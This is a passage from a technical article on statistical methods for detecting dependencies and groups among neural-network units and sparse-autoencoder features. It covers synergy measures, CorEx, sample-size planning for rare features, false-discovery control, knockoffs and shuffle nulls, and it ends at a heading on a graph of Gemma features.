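A three-way relation like this leaves no trace in pairwise correlations only when the units are on about half the time. Suppose instead that features 1 and 2 fire independently, each on 0.2% of tokens, and feature 3 fires when exactly one of them does. Feature 3 then has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others. The relation looks like a pair of positive links, because "exactly one" differs from "at least one" only on the four in a million tokens where both fire. Even if features 1 and 2 each fire on 10% of tokens, the correlation is 0.62.

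For sparse features, pairwise methods would probably find the members of such a group but misdescribe how they interact. Safaai and Sabatini found the same kind of substitution in brain recordings. Groups that pairwise methods miss completely are a more realistic worry for neurons and attention heads, especially when the analyst splits each unit's activations at their median.

### Searching for larger groups

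A dictionary of 32,768 features has 5.9 trillion sets of three. A computer that checked a million sets a second would need 68 days for these and about 1,500 years for the sets of four. Yet a search that stops at triples can miss larger groups, because a parity relation can involve any number of units. If n − 1 units are independent and the last one records whether an odd number of them are on, the units in every smaller set are independent. Total correlation for the whole set stays at 1 bit as n grows, while O-information falls to −(n − 2). Screening by pairwise correlation can't shorten the search for such a group, because every pair in it is independent.

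Latent-factor methods avoid listing the sets. They look for a hidden variable Z that explains a group's dependence, so that the units are nearly independent once Z is known. The amount that Z explains is

TC(X) − TC(X | Z) = Σ I(Xi; Z) − I(X; Z)

where X stands for all the units together. The method finds a few such factors and then measures how much information each unit shares with each factor. Units that share enough form a group, and one unit can belong to several.

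*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) builds on CorEx (Correlation Explanation), a family of these methods. The computation CorEx needs grows in proportion to the number of factors, units and rows, whereas the number of possible groups doubles with every added unit.

The saving comes from assuming that a few factors account for each group's dependence. This works very well for redundancy. For three identical units, an on/off factor equal to their common value explains all 2 bits of their dependence. In the parity example, the best fixed rule for assigning the four patterns to an on/off factor explains only 0.12 of the 1 bit. Linear CorEx, the version that Kerby and colleagues mainly use, misses parity entirely because it treats the data as jointly normal. Total correlation then depends only on the pairwise correlations,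 which are all zero here.

### Local CorEx on trained networks

*Local CorEx*, a method from Kerby and colleagues, partly makes up for this by first sorting the data into clusters of similar inputs and then running CorEx within each cluster. This in effect holds a coarse property of the input fixed, like estimating links separately for each topic. In the parity example, if the clusters happened to separate rows with unit 3 on from rows with unit 3 off, units 1 and 2 would correlate at −1 in one cluster and +1 in the other.

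One test of Local CorEx used artificial data drawn from two normal distributions with different sets of correlated variables. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the true groups. With 1,000 samples from each distribution and well-separated clusters, Local CorEx scored 0.90, compared with 0.60 for CorEx on the pooled data. When the distributions shared most of their groups, the gain was small, from 0.86 to 0.91. With only ten samples from each, splitting the data lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.71. The true groups were blocks of correlated variables, which pairwise methods can also find, so the experiment supports splitting the data but provides little evidence about synergy.

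They then studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, using a cluster of test images that were mostly 4s and 9s. One experiment tested *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off some neurons, here half of them, so that the network cannot rely on any single one. Researchers generally assume that this makes networks store information redundantly. At each depth, Kerby and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks, one with dropout and one without, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights. They then summed the total correlation that the first five factors explained.

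| Layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers: first | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two hidden layers: second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers: first | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three hidden layers: second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three hidden layers: third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled total correlation in later layers and slightly reduced it in the first. The researchers suggest that the first layer detects simple local patterns, and that duplicating these detectors helps little. The increase in later layers is most naturally interpreted as redundancy, because the estimate comes from a linear factor model that responds mainly to shared variation. Total correlation alone could not show this, since synergy also raises it.

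They also deleted the 50 neurons most closely tied to the first factor, a quarter of the first hidden layer. This reduced accuracy mainly on three clusters with many 4s and 9s and barely changed it on almost all the others. Deleting the top 80 neurons from the second layer, 40% of it, had a similar effect. But the second factor in that layer mattered little, since deleting a quarter of the neurons barely changed the network's overall performance.

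This is decent evidence that some of the groups have a specific role, but the researchers learned the factors from data that included the network's output scores, so the choice of neurons already drew on information about the digits. Their main comparison is also between clusters of images, not between the chosen neurons and random ones.

### What papers mean by "synergy"

In information theory, synergy requires at least three variables, and the O-information of any pair is zero. Several interpretability papers use "synergy" to mean something else.

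Chouman and colleagues label two units "synergistic" if their Pearson correlation is above 0.7 and "antagonistic" if it is below −0.5. They say the labels describe co-activation, not a causal mechanism. "Synergistic" is still an unfortunate word, because highly correlated units largely repeat each other. Two jointly normal units with a correlation of 0.7 share about half a bit of information, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy. In their own software, they describe pairs correlated above 0.9 as redundant and suggest removing some of them, so the same pair can be both "synergistic" and redundant.

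Klindt and colleagues use the word for the gain in interpretability from adding two neurons. Most pairings lowered the interpretability score, but some uncorrelated neurons gave a very interpretable sum. Neurons that were already easy to interpret gained the least from their best partner, and the researchers found the same pattern in recordings from monkey visual cortex. Each neuron's best partner is the highest scorer among the 255 others in the layer, so part of the gain is probably luck.

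Such a pair could be synergistic in the information-theoretic sense, but only in relation to a third variable, such as the concept that the sum represents. Suppose two independent neurons are each on half the time and a concept is present exactly when both are on. Each neuron alone provides 0.31 bits about the concept, while the two together provide 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 more than the sum of their separate amounts. The O-information of the two neurons and the concept is therefore −0.19 bits. Measuring this synergy requires a label for the concept on every input, which a table of activations does not contain.

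## How many activations are needed

For every method described so far, the number of activations needed to estimate links reliably depends on how strong the links are, how many pairs the analyst tests, how often the units fire, and how similar tokens from the same text are. For SAE features, the firing rate often matters most.

### Planning for one partial correlation

The sampling error of a correlation depends on the true correlation, which makes planning awkward. R. A. Fisher's transformation largely removes this dependence:

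z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For weak correlations, z is almost equal to r. If the rows are independent and the units are jointly normal, a partial correlation given k other units has a standard error on the z scale of about

1 / √(n − k − 3)

For an 80% chance of detecting a link, its true z must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance cut-off. The analyst therefore needs

n − k − 3 = ((cut-off + 0.84) / z)²

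with the cut-off in standard errors.

An SAE with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs of features. If none of the pairs had a real link, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about 6.7 million false links. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so that the chance of even one false link is at most 5%. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 6.27 standard errors. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.05 then takes about 20,200 samples more than the number of conditioning variables, or about 36,600 samples when conditioning on all 16,382 other features.

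| Partial correlation | Samples beyond k, one pair chosen in advance | Samples beyond k, all 134 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 780 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 20,200 |
| 0.02 | 19,600 | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 78,500 | 505,000 |

Testing every pair instead of one takes only 6.4 times as many samples, while detecting a link half as strong takes four times as many. The number of samples needed therefore depends more on the weakest link worth finding than on the size of the dictionary. Finding large groups with a shared driver this way takes many samples, because dilution weakens their partial correlations, which fell to 0.05 in the earlier group of 20 units.

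### Rare firing

The figure of 20,200 is far too low for rare features. Suppose two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and their on/off records have a correlation of 0.05. They fire together on about 51 tokens in a million, which is 51 times the rate expected by chance. But in 20,000 tokens, each feature fires about 20 times, and the two fire together about once. If the whole dictionary fired at this rate, about 2% of unrelated pairs, or 2.7 million, would also fire together at least once in that sample. A test based on the counts themselves needs about 200,000 tokens.

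If two features fire independently at rates p1 and p2, the expected number of joint firings in n tokens is n × p1 × p2. When this number is small compared with n, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing no joint firings is e^(−n × p1 × p2).

Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens should fire together on average once per million tokens. In a sample of one million tokens, there is a 37% chance that they never do. With a dictionary of 16,384 such features, all independent, about 49 million pairs would never fire together in that sample. These pairs would look perfectly mutually exclusive only because the sample is too small.

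The next table gives the tokens needed for an 80% chance of detecting a relation between two features, with the same Bonferroni correction. The calculation assumes independent tokens and does not condition on other features, so the figures are minimums.

| Joint firings compared with chance | Joint firings expected by chance | Tokens if both fire on 0.1% | Tokens if both fire on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
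| Ten times as many | 2 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| Twice as many | 70 | 70 million | 700,000 |
| Half as many | 160 | 160 million | 1.6 million |
| None | 22 | 22 million | 220,000 |

Showing that two units never fire together takes eleven times as many tokens as showing that they fire together ten times more often than chance, and showing partial exclusion takes far more. Reports of a negative link should include the number of joint firings expected by chance. This applies to the negative couplings that Bhalla and colleagues interpret as features dividing up a concept, because they did not test how the couplings change with the number of tokens.

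A targeted set of inputs can greatly reduce the number of activations needed. Bhalla and colleagues' dataset for days of the week has 420 prompts. Suppose the prompts cover the days evenly and each of seven features fires only for its own day. If two of these features were independent, they would fire together on about 8.6 prompts, so finding no joint firings is strong evidence of exclusion. In general text, it would take about 8.6 million tokens to reach the same expected count for two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens. However, each prompt names only one day, so the template itself may cause the exclusion.

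### Tokens from the same text

All these figures are counts of independent samples, but tokens from the same text are not independent. A feature for legal vocabulary may fire dozens of times in one contract and never in the next hundred texts. Its firings in that contract provide little evidence about text in general.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. For the correlation between two otherwise unrelated units, it is approximately

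n / (1 + 2 Σ a_t b_t), summing over lags t = 1, 2, …

where a_t is the correlation of unit 1 with its own value t tokens earlier, and b_t is the same for unit 2. If both start at 0.9 and shrink by a factor of 0.9 with each further token, the denominator is 9.5, and 20,200 effective samples require about 192,000 tokens. If only one of the units has any such persistence, the products are zero and nothing is lost.

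Topic causes a different kind of dependence, one that does not fade with distance within a text. Suppose each text contributes m tokens. For each token, multiply the two units' deviations from their means, and let c be the correlation between these products for two tokens from the same text. The effective sample size is then about

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

With c = 0.05, a million tokens are equivalent to about 19,600 independent samples if they come from 1,000 texts, and about 290,000 if they come from 20,000 texts (50 per text). So it is much better to record a few tokens from many texts than many tokens from a few. Copies of the same text should be removed first, since they add tokens but hardly any information.

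In practice, the analyst can estimate the effective sample size without knowing a_t, b_t or c.

1. Divide the data into blocks of equal size, each made up of whole texts.
2. Compute the ordinary correlation of a pair of units in each block and convert it to z.
3. Find the variance of z across the blocks. The effective size of one block is about 3 plus 1 divided by this variance.
4. Multiply by the number of blocks.

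For example, suppose 100 blocks of 10,000 tokens give values of z with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with the 0.01 expected if tokens were independent. Each block is then equivalent to about 403 independent samples, and the full million tokens to about 40,300, or 4% of the token count. This effective sample size differs between pairs, so the analyst should calculate it for a range of pairs and use the low values to decide how many tokens to collect.

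Rare features may not fire often enough in each block for this to work. One can instead count a pair's joint firings in each block and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is about 1 if tokens are independent. If it is 5, establishing complete exclusion between two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens takes about 110 million tokens instead of 22 million. Penalised estimates have no simple formula for their error, but one can estimate it by resampling whole texts with replacement and refitting the model each time.

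### Theoretical requirements for the sparse methods

In Fisher's formula, each unit held fixed reduces the effective sample size by one. Sparse methods can avoid most of this loss if each unit has few direct links. Let d be the largest number of direct links any unit has. In the table, "of the order of" means up to a constant that depends on the data.

| Method | Samples sufficient to recover the graph | Weakest link it can find |
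|---|---|---|
| Nodewise lasso | Of the order of d log p | Of the order of √(log p / n) |
| Graphical lasso | Of the order of d² log p | Of the order of √(log p / n) |
| Ising model with lasso penalty | Of the order of d³ log p | Of the order of √(d log p / n) |

In *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008) proved the result for the graphical lasso and derived the result for the other lasso from earlier work by Wainwright. They suspect that the d² for the graphical lasso reflects their method of proof more than a real difference. The Ising result is from Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*.

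In these results, the number of activations needed depends little on the number of units. Going from 512 units to 32,768 raises log p by only two thirds. The maximum number of links per unit, d, matters much more, since doubling it multiplies the Ising requirement by eight. A single unit with many links therefore raises the requirement for recovering the whole graph.

All three methods need an *incoherence* condition, sometimes called irrepresentability. Roughly, the units not directly linked to a given unit must not be too predictable from the units that are. Near-duplicate units can easily violate this condition. The graphical lasso uses a version that concerns pairs of units, and its bound on the number of activations needed includes the factor (1 + 8/α)², where α is the margin by which the condition holds. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the bound about 90 times as large.

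If the condition fails, more data may not help. Ravikumar and colleagues repeat an example by Meinshausen with four units. Units 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, units 1 and 4 each have correlation ρ with both, and units 1 and 4 have no direct link. When ρ is above about 0.23, the graphical lasso cannot recover this graph from any number of samples. The nodewise lasso's condition holds up to ρ = 0.5. The arrangement is not unusual, as it arises whenever two independent units both feed into the same two later units.

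The number of activations needed also depends on their distribution. The log p in the graphical lasso's requirement assumes that very large values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If we can assume only that the fourth moment (the average fourth power of an activation) is finite, the bound grows faster than p². On/off features are bounded, so the log p still applies to them, but the constant is larger for features that rarely fire. A feature that fires 0.1% of the time has rescaled values as large as about 32, which makes the bound more than 3,000 times as large as it is for normal data.

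Rare firing is an even bigger problem for the Ising result. The model that Ravikumar and colleagues analysed has no fields, so every unit is on half the time. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, a token carries about 640 times less information about a weak coupling between them than if each were on half the time. At 0.1%, it carries about 60,000 times less.

Their simulations support the general pattern. They used grids in which each unit had four or eight neighbours and star-shaped graphs in which one unit had all the links, each with 64, 100 or 225 units. The curves for the three sizes nearly coincided when plotted against n / (10 d log p), which suggests that the real requirement grows with d rather than d³. For the largest four-neighbour grid, the simulations used roughly 20 to 430 samples, whereas the explicit bound in the proof would require at least 870,000 even under the most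 favourable conditions. The theory therefore helps in judging how the requirement changes with d or p, but not in choosing n.

Both proofs also assume independent samples. Ravikumar and colleagues expect similar results for weakly dependent samples but leave this to future work. Until such results exist, the effective sample size is a reasonable substitute for n.

### Noise in canonical correlations

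Even with more samples than units, canonical correlation analysis can find a strong relation in pure noise. For two large sets of p independent noise units each, the top canonical correlation is close to

2 √((p/n)(1 − p/n))

provided that n is at least 2p. The table applies this formula to two sets of 50.

| Samples | Samples per unit, counting both sets | Top canonical correlation from noise |
|---|---|---|
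| 100 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.10 |

So a correlation of 0.8 from 200 samples is no evidence of a relation, but 0.3 from 5,000 is fairly good evidence. When the sets are the same size, the value depends only on the number of samples per unit.

Published studies show much the same dependence. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington et al., 2024) collected 100 analyses from 31 publications that related brain measurements to behaviour. The number of samples per variable alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations, even though the studies used different datasets and types of brain scan. Most of the studies had fewer than ten samples per variable.

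To find out how many samples are enough, Helmer and colleagues simulated normally distributed data with one planted relation between two sets of variables. They required a 90% chance of detecting the relation and at most 10% error in the correlation, weights, loadings and scores (the weighted sums). With a true correlation of 0.3, this took about 50 samples per variable, counting the variables in both sets. Weaker correlations needed many more.

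They then tested the method on real brain data, reduced to 100 components in each set. With 948 people, or about five per component, they found a statistically significant relation, but the weights changed greatly between subsamples. With 20,000 people, or 100 per component, the weights were stable, and the correlation settled at about 0.5 in both the fitted and held-out data. In smaller samples, the fitted correlation was too high and the held-out correlation too low, by similar amounts. A large gap between the two correlations is therefore a sign that the sample is too small.

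In other studies too, detecting a relation took less data than identifying the variables behind it. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, a few hundred people were enough for detection. Held-out correlations were indistinguishable from zero with fewer than 213 people, and they exceeded those from shuffled data only with 487 or more. In *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, even with data from more than 9,000 children, the main component linking brain structure to behavioural problems was statistically significant but not consistently stable. Its canonical correlation was only 0.13. The component for cognitive test scores, with a correlation of 0.21, was stable.

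*Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, a review of psychiatric research, cites recommended minimums of 10, 42 and 50 participants per variable and notes that most of the studies it covers had fewer than 10. When searching for specific units, 50 is the more sensible starting point because the weights matter as much as the correlation. At 50 samples per feature, two layers with 16,384 features each would need about 1.6 million effective samples. If each token counts as 4% of an independent sample, as in the earlier example, that is about 41 million tokens.

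This rule applies to ordinary CCA. Sparse CCA can work with far fewer samples when the true group is small, as in the simulations by Wu and colleagues. But Helmer and colleagues found that the advantage of a sparse method may depend on the true pattern of weights, so it would be unwise to rely on a smaller sample without checking.

For methods that maximise covariance, such as the Witten algorithm, agreement between subsamples is weaker evidence that the weights are right than it is for CCA. Helmer and colleagues found that partial least squares, which maximises covariance without sparsity limits, can give similar weights in every subsample even when they are wrong. In small samples, the weights lean towards the direction in which each set varies most, whether or not that direction is related to the other set. Comparing the weights with each set's first principal component helps to identify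 this problem.

### Simulating the planned analysis

The safest way to choose n is to simulate the whole analysis, because no formula covers rare firing, dependent tokens, a penalty and a clustering step together. Magrans de Abril and colleagues recommend first testing any method on synthetic networks with known connections. They also describe earlier work that plotted the share of true connections found against recording length, an approach that also suits SAE features.

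1. *Record a pilot sample.* Take a modest number of tokens from each of several thousand texts. Measure every unit's firing rate and estimate the effective sample size.
2. *Remove the existing links.* Cut the texts to equal length and shuffle their order separately for each unit. This keeps each unit's firing rate and its runs of activity within a text, but breaks its relations with other units.
3. *Plant groups.* Choose units with typical firing rates. To create a positive group, move some of the members' firings onto the same tokens. To create an exclusive group, find tokens on which two members fire together and move one of the firings elsewhere. Moving firings instead of adding or deleting them keeps the rates unchanged. Make the relations as weak as the weakest ones worth finding, and vary the size of the groups.
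4. *Run the full analysis* at several values of n, including the firing-rate filter, the choice of penalty and the grouping step. Repeat it with different planted groups.
5. *Plot recovery against n.* Show the share of planted links found at a fixed number of false links, and the share of groups recovered. Use separate curves for positive and negative links and for common and rare units.

One can simulate more tokens than the pilot contains by drawing whole texts with replacement before the shuffle in step 2. Step 5 should use the number of false links rather than a percentage, because a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 1.3 million false links among 134 million pairs.

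The probability of detecting a link can rise with the number of tokens in very different ways, depending on the kind of link. For example, suppose two features each fire on 0.1% of independent tokens, and we use the same Bonferroni correction as before. If they fire together twice as often as chance, the probability of detecting the link is about 9% with 30 million tokens, 80% with 70 million and 99% with 100 million. If they never fire together, the probability is zero below about 22 million tokens and 100% above it. A plot that averages the two kinds of link would hide this jump.

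If a curve is still rising at the largest practical n, the analyst can raise the minimum firing rate, choose inputs on which the features of interest fire more often, or look only for stronger links. Without one of these changes, the analyst should treat a missing link at that sample size as unknown rather than absent.

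## Controlling false links

One SAE for Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model, has 131,072 features, which form 8.6 billion pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level could produce about 430 million false links by chance alone. Corrections for multiple testing control these chance links. Ruling out associations between two features that are due entirely to a third requires a suitable *null*, which is comparison data in which the link under test is absent.

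### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction in the sample-size calculations limits the chance of reporting any false links. In most searches, a few false links are acceptable if they make up a small share of the results. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of reported links that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that keeps the FDR below a chosen level q. It requires a p-value for each of the M pairs. A pair's p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pair had no link.

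1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/M.
3. Report the first k pairs as links.

Among M unlinked pairs, about Mt have p-values below t. If k pairs in total have p-values below t, the fraction of false links among them is at most about Mt/k. Step 2 finds the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

A 16,384-feature SAE has 134 million pairs of features. If 10,000 links are strong enough to detect and q is 10%, the procedure reports about 11,100 links, of which about 1,100 are false. Its cut-off is 4.46 standard errors, compared with 6.27 for Bonferroni. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.05 therefore takes about 11,200 samples beyond the number of conditioning variables, rather than the 20,200 needed with Bonferroni.

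The guarantee covers independent tests, but two pairs that share a feature give related p-values. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure also works under one kind of positive dependence. Under any other kind of dependence, dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M preserves the guarantee. With 134 million pairs this sum is 19.3, so a q of 10% becomes 0.5%. Two-sided tests of correlated features generally fall outside the positive-dependence result, but the worst cases are rather contrived, and most analysts use the original procedure.

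Dependence also makes the false discovery rate (FDR) less informative about any one dataset. If several features are near-duplicates, a chance link to one of them tends to come with false links to the others. An FDR of 10% could therefore mean that a tenth of the links are false in every dataset, or that nine datasets in ten have no false links and the tenth has only false ones.

The false discovery rate (FDR) describes the whole list, so it may not hold for part of it. A list of 10,000 links with an FDR of 3% could contain 300 negative links that are all false. Someone interested in negative links should run the procedure on those alone.

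### Getting valid p-values

Rare features can make the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure fail because their p-values can be far too small. Suppose every feature in a dictionary of 131,072 fires on 200 of 200,000 independent tokens, and no two features are related. A pair then fires together 0.2 times on average, and the chance of two or more joint firings is 1.8%. But Fisher's transformation, which treats the correlation as roughly normal, gives two joint firings a p-value of 0.00006, which is 300 times too small. At a 10% false discovery rate, the procedure would report every such pair, producing about 150 million false links.

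For ordinary co-firing, the remedy is to compute the p-value from the counts, as Fisher's exact test does. Conditional measures have no equally simple remedy. Lasso regression, for example, doesn't supply p-values, because its penalty biases the coefficients towards zero.

Weidong Liu published a method for controlling false links in jointly normal data in 2013. It fits the nodewise lasso, computes the covariance of each pair's residuals, corrects it for bias and applies a cut-off much like Benjamini and Hochberg's. *Estimation of the complexity of a network under a Gaussian graphical model* (2026) runs the method on simulated data with 200 observations and between 100 and 1,000 variables. The largest simulation has only about 500,000 pairs, and normal data are much easier to handle than SAE features.

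Methods that explicitly control false discoveries can produce considerably different graphs from methods that don't. On the activity of 26 genes in 133 people with breast cancer, *A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets* (2026) found markedly denser graphs with some methods that lack this control. Nobody knows the true graph for these genes, so the comparison can't show whether the extra links are false.

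### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed a different approach in 2010, which they called *stability selection*. The analyst repeats the search on many random halves of the data and keeps the links that appear in at least a fraction π of them, where π is above one half. If each half gives s links on average, the expected number of false links is at most

s² / ((2π − 1)M)

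With s = 10,000, M = 134 million and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.93, about one false link. The bound requires no p-values, so it is convenient for the lasso. It assumes that the method is no worse than guessing and that every unlinked pair is equally likely to appear. The second assumption is doubtful because firing rates differ so much between SAE features. For text, the halves should consist of whole documents.

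A link that a confounder creates will appear in every half-sample, so stability is evidence only against sampling noise. Stability selection can also reject real links. If a feature depends on a concept that two near-duplicate features both represent, the lasso may select one duplicate in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Neither link then reaches a threshold of 0.9, even though every run links the feature to one of the two.

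A related method, StARS, uses stability to choose the penalty. According to *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026), StARS fits the graph to many half-size subsamples and records the proportion Π in which each pair is linked. The instability of a pair is 2Π(1 − Π), the chance that the pair is linked in only one of two graphs fitted to random subsamples. The analyst averages this over all pairs, picks the weakest penalty that keeps the average below a limit, usually 0.05, and refits the graph to all the data.

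The average is a poor guide for a large dictionary, because nearly all pairs have no link in any subsample. If a million pairs of the 131,072 features were each linked in half of the subsamples, which is as unstable as a pair can be, the average over all 8.6 billion pairs would still be only 0.00006. The usual limit would therefore allow an almost entirely random graph. Averaging only over pairs that are linked in at least one subsample would make more sense. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection* also extends StARS to several conditions at once, which might help an analyst compare features' links in different kinds of text.

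### Knockoffs

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced *knockoffs* in 2015. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a predictor. It has the same relations with the other predictors as the original does, but no direct link to the target. The analyst puts the originals and their copies into one regression and computes, for each predictor j,

W_j = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

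If the original has no direct link to the target either, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of values at or below −t therefore estimates how many of the values at or above t are false. The procedure selects every predictor with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

Comparing each predictor with its knockoff copy controls the false discovery rate at any sample size, provided that the copies have the right distribution. Unlike shuffling, this comparison preserves the relations among predictors, so it tests for direct links.

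Many SAE features may have fewer than ten direct links. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a search at q = 10% selects either at least ten predictors or none, so running the procedure separately for each feature could give an empty graph. Jinzhou Li and Marloes Maathuis addressed this for normally distributed data in 2021 by choosing the cut-offs for all the regressions together.

Making the copies is harder because it requires a model of the joint distribution of all the features. Copies drawn from a normal distribution would be nonzero on nearly every token, unlike the originals. An Ising model could produce on/off copies, but the guarantee would then depend on that model.

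Near-duplicate features reduce power even with a perfect model. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, a copy of the first must also have a correlation of 0.99 with the second. The copy and its original then have a correlation of at least 0.96, so the regression has little basis for selecting the original over the copy.

### What a shuffle tests

The most common null shuffles each feature's activations over tokens independently, which keeps the firing rates and destroys all dependence between features. A false link can easily beat this null. In the first section's example, unit 3 accounted for the whole correlation between units 1 and 2, but shrinkage with α = 0.1 left them with a partial correlation of 0.09. In shuffled data with 10,000 independent rows, the same calculation gives values around zero with a standard error of 0.009, so the false link is ten standard errors away. A null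 that kept both units' relations with unit 3 would give values around 0.09, and the link would not stand out.

The lasso often picks a wrong feature because that feature resembles a real neighbour. Shuffling removes the real neighbours, so this kind of mistake can't occur in shuffled data. The number of links in shuffled data can therefore be well below the number of false direct links in the real data.

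Shuffling individual tokens also breaks up the runs of activity within a text, so it underestimates how much correlations vary by chance. In an earlier example, a million tokens were equivalent to only about 40,300 independent samples. The correlation between two unrelated units then has a standard error of 0.005, but the estimate from shuffled data is 0.001. With a cut-off of 0.004, about 42% of unrelated pairs in the real data would exceed it, compared with only 0.006% of shuffled pairs.

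Language model activations contain a lot of slowly changing information. *Priors in Time* proposes an SAE that splits activations into a part that reflects the context and a residual the context cannot explain. Shuffling single tokens treats both parts as if they changed at random from one token to the next.

The analyst can avoid this by shuffling whole texts, as in the simulation for choosing a sample size. A stricter version keeps each feature's activations in their own text and rotates them by a random number of positions, so that activations pushed off the end wrap around to the start. This preserves the number of firings in each text, and therefore most of the effect of topic.

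The two French features from the first section fire together on 0.4% of tokens, although they are independent within French text. Shuffling whole texts lowers this to 0.04%, so the pair appears strongly linked. Rotation within texts leaves it at 0.4%, which correctly suggests that the features have nothing in common beyond the language.

| Null | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
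| Shuffle tokens separately for each feature | Firing rates | Some dependence, if tokens are independent |
| Shuffle whole texts separately for each feature | Firing rates and runs within texts | Some dependence, possibly through topic |
| Rotate each feature within each text | The above, plus the number of firings in each text | The features favour the same or related positions |
| Resample one feature given the others | That feature's relations with all features except the one under test | A direct link, relative to the recorded features |
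| Simulate from a model fitted without the link | Every relation in the fitted model | A direct link, if the model is right |

### Testing for a direct link

*Conditional resampling* replaces the activity of one feature with new values that depend on every other feature except the one under test. Candès and colleagues described the general version, the conditional randomisation test, in 2018. For on/off features i and j, the method has five steps.

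1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts feature i from all the other features except j.
2. Compute the probability that feature i fires on each token.
3. Draw a new on/off record for feature i from these probabilities.
4. Estimate the link between i and j again, using the new record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is one plus the number of new estimates at least as strong as the original, divided by one plus the number of repeats.

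The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues use for SAE features has this logistic form when the coupling between i and j is set to zero. If that form is right, the null can correct even for a flawed measure. For the two features whose shared drivers gave them a partial correlation of 0.05 without a direct link, the partial correlation in the resampled records would also average 0.05, so the test would not flag it as a link.

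The test needs too many repeats to run on every pair, so it is practical only for a shortlist. Reporting 50,000 links out of 8.6 billion pairs at an FDR of 10% requires p-values of about 0.0000006, which takes about 1.7 million repeats per pair. If an earlier search has narrowed the pairs to 50,000, and half of them pass, the p-value cut-off is 0.05 and a few hundred repeats per pair are enough. The earlier search must use different texts, because the shortlisted pairs will look more strongly linked than they are in the texts used to select them.

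Simulation from a fitted model takes more computation but can test the whole analysis. The analyst fits an Ising model, sets the couplings under test to zero, refits the rest and generates new data by updating one feature at a time. Running the full search on these data, including any screening and grouping, shows how often it falsely reports the removed links. The analyst can test many links at once by removing a random set. But standard Ising simulations produce independent tokens, so they omit the dependence between tokens in the same document.

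Both methods depend on the model, and neither can account for a confounder missing from the table. They also fail on a complete set of TopK codes, where a correct model would reproduce the original record.

### What screening discards

Regressing each of 131,072 features on all the others, even once, takes a lot of computation. Large studies therefore usually shortlist candidate predictors first, most often by ordinary correlation. Jianqing Fan and Jinchi Lv named this *sure independence screening* in 2008. Their guarantee that the shortlist keeps every real predictor assumes that each one has a noticeable correlation with the target. The hidden link in the first section violates this assumption, so screening by correlation discards it before the conditional step can find it.

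More data does not solve this problem. *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* (2026) simulates it with up to 312,500 observations. As the sample grows, a lasso with access to every feature should end up selecting 11 of them, but only five if the features are first screened at a 5% FDR. The smaller set is not necessarily worse for every purpose, because some of the links that the screen removes may come from colliders.

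Screening alone also does not keep out false links. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data in which 25 variables truly predicted the target. The table shows averages over 100 datasets for the sparse-graph scenario. MCP is a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less than the lasso does.

| Method | Variables selected | True predictors found | Share of selections that were false |
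|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by correlation, then lasso | 172 | 61% | 91% |
| The paper's repeated screening, with lasso | 101 | 67% | 84% |
| The paper's repeated screening, with MCP | 5 | 21% | 0% |

The better screen reduced false selections slightly, but the choice of penalty mattered far more. MCP avoided false selections but missed about 20 of the 25 true predictors. A nodewise search repeats this single-target regression for every feature, so a share of false selections this large would make the graph unusable.

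A more lenient screen loses fewer real links. The software in *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026) can drop the pairs with the weakest 20% of correlations, but it always keeps pairs supported by prior knowledge. An SAE analyst could similarly protect some pairs, for example those whose dictionary directions suggest absorption. However, dropping a fifth of the candidates would still leave each of the 131,072 features with about 105,000 possible neighbours.

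Screening also reduces the number of features each regression controls for. If topic weakly influences hundreds of features, none of them may correlate strongly enough with a given feature to make its shortlist. Together they might have tracked the topic well, and without them the regression can produce links that are explained by topic.

### A graph of 131,072 Gemma features

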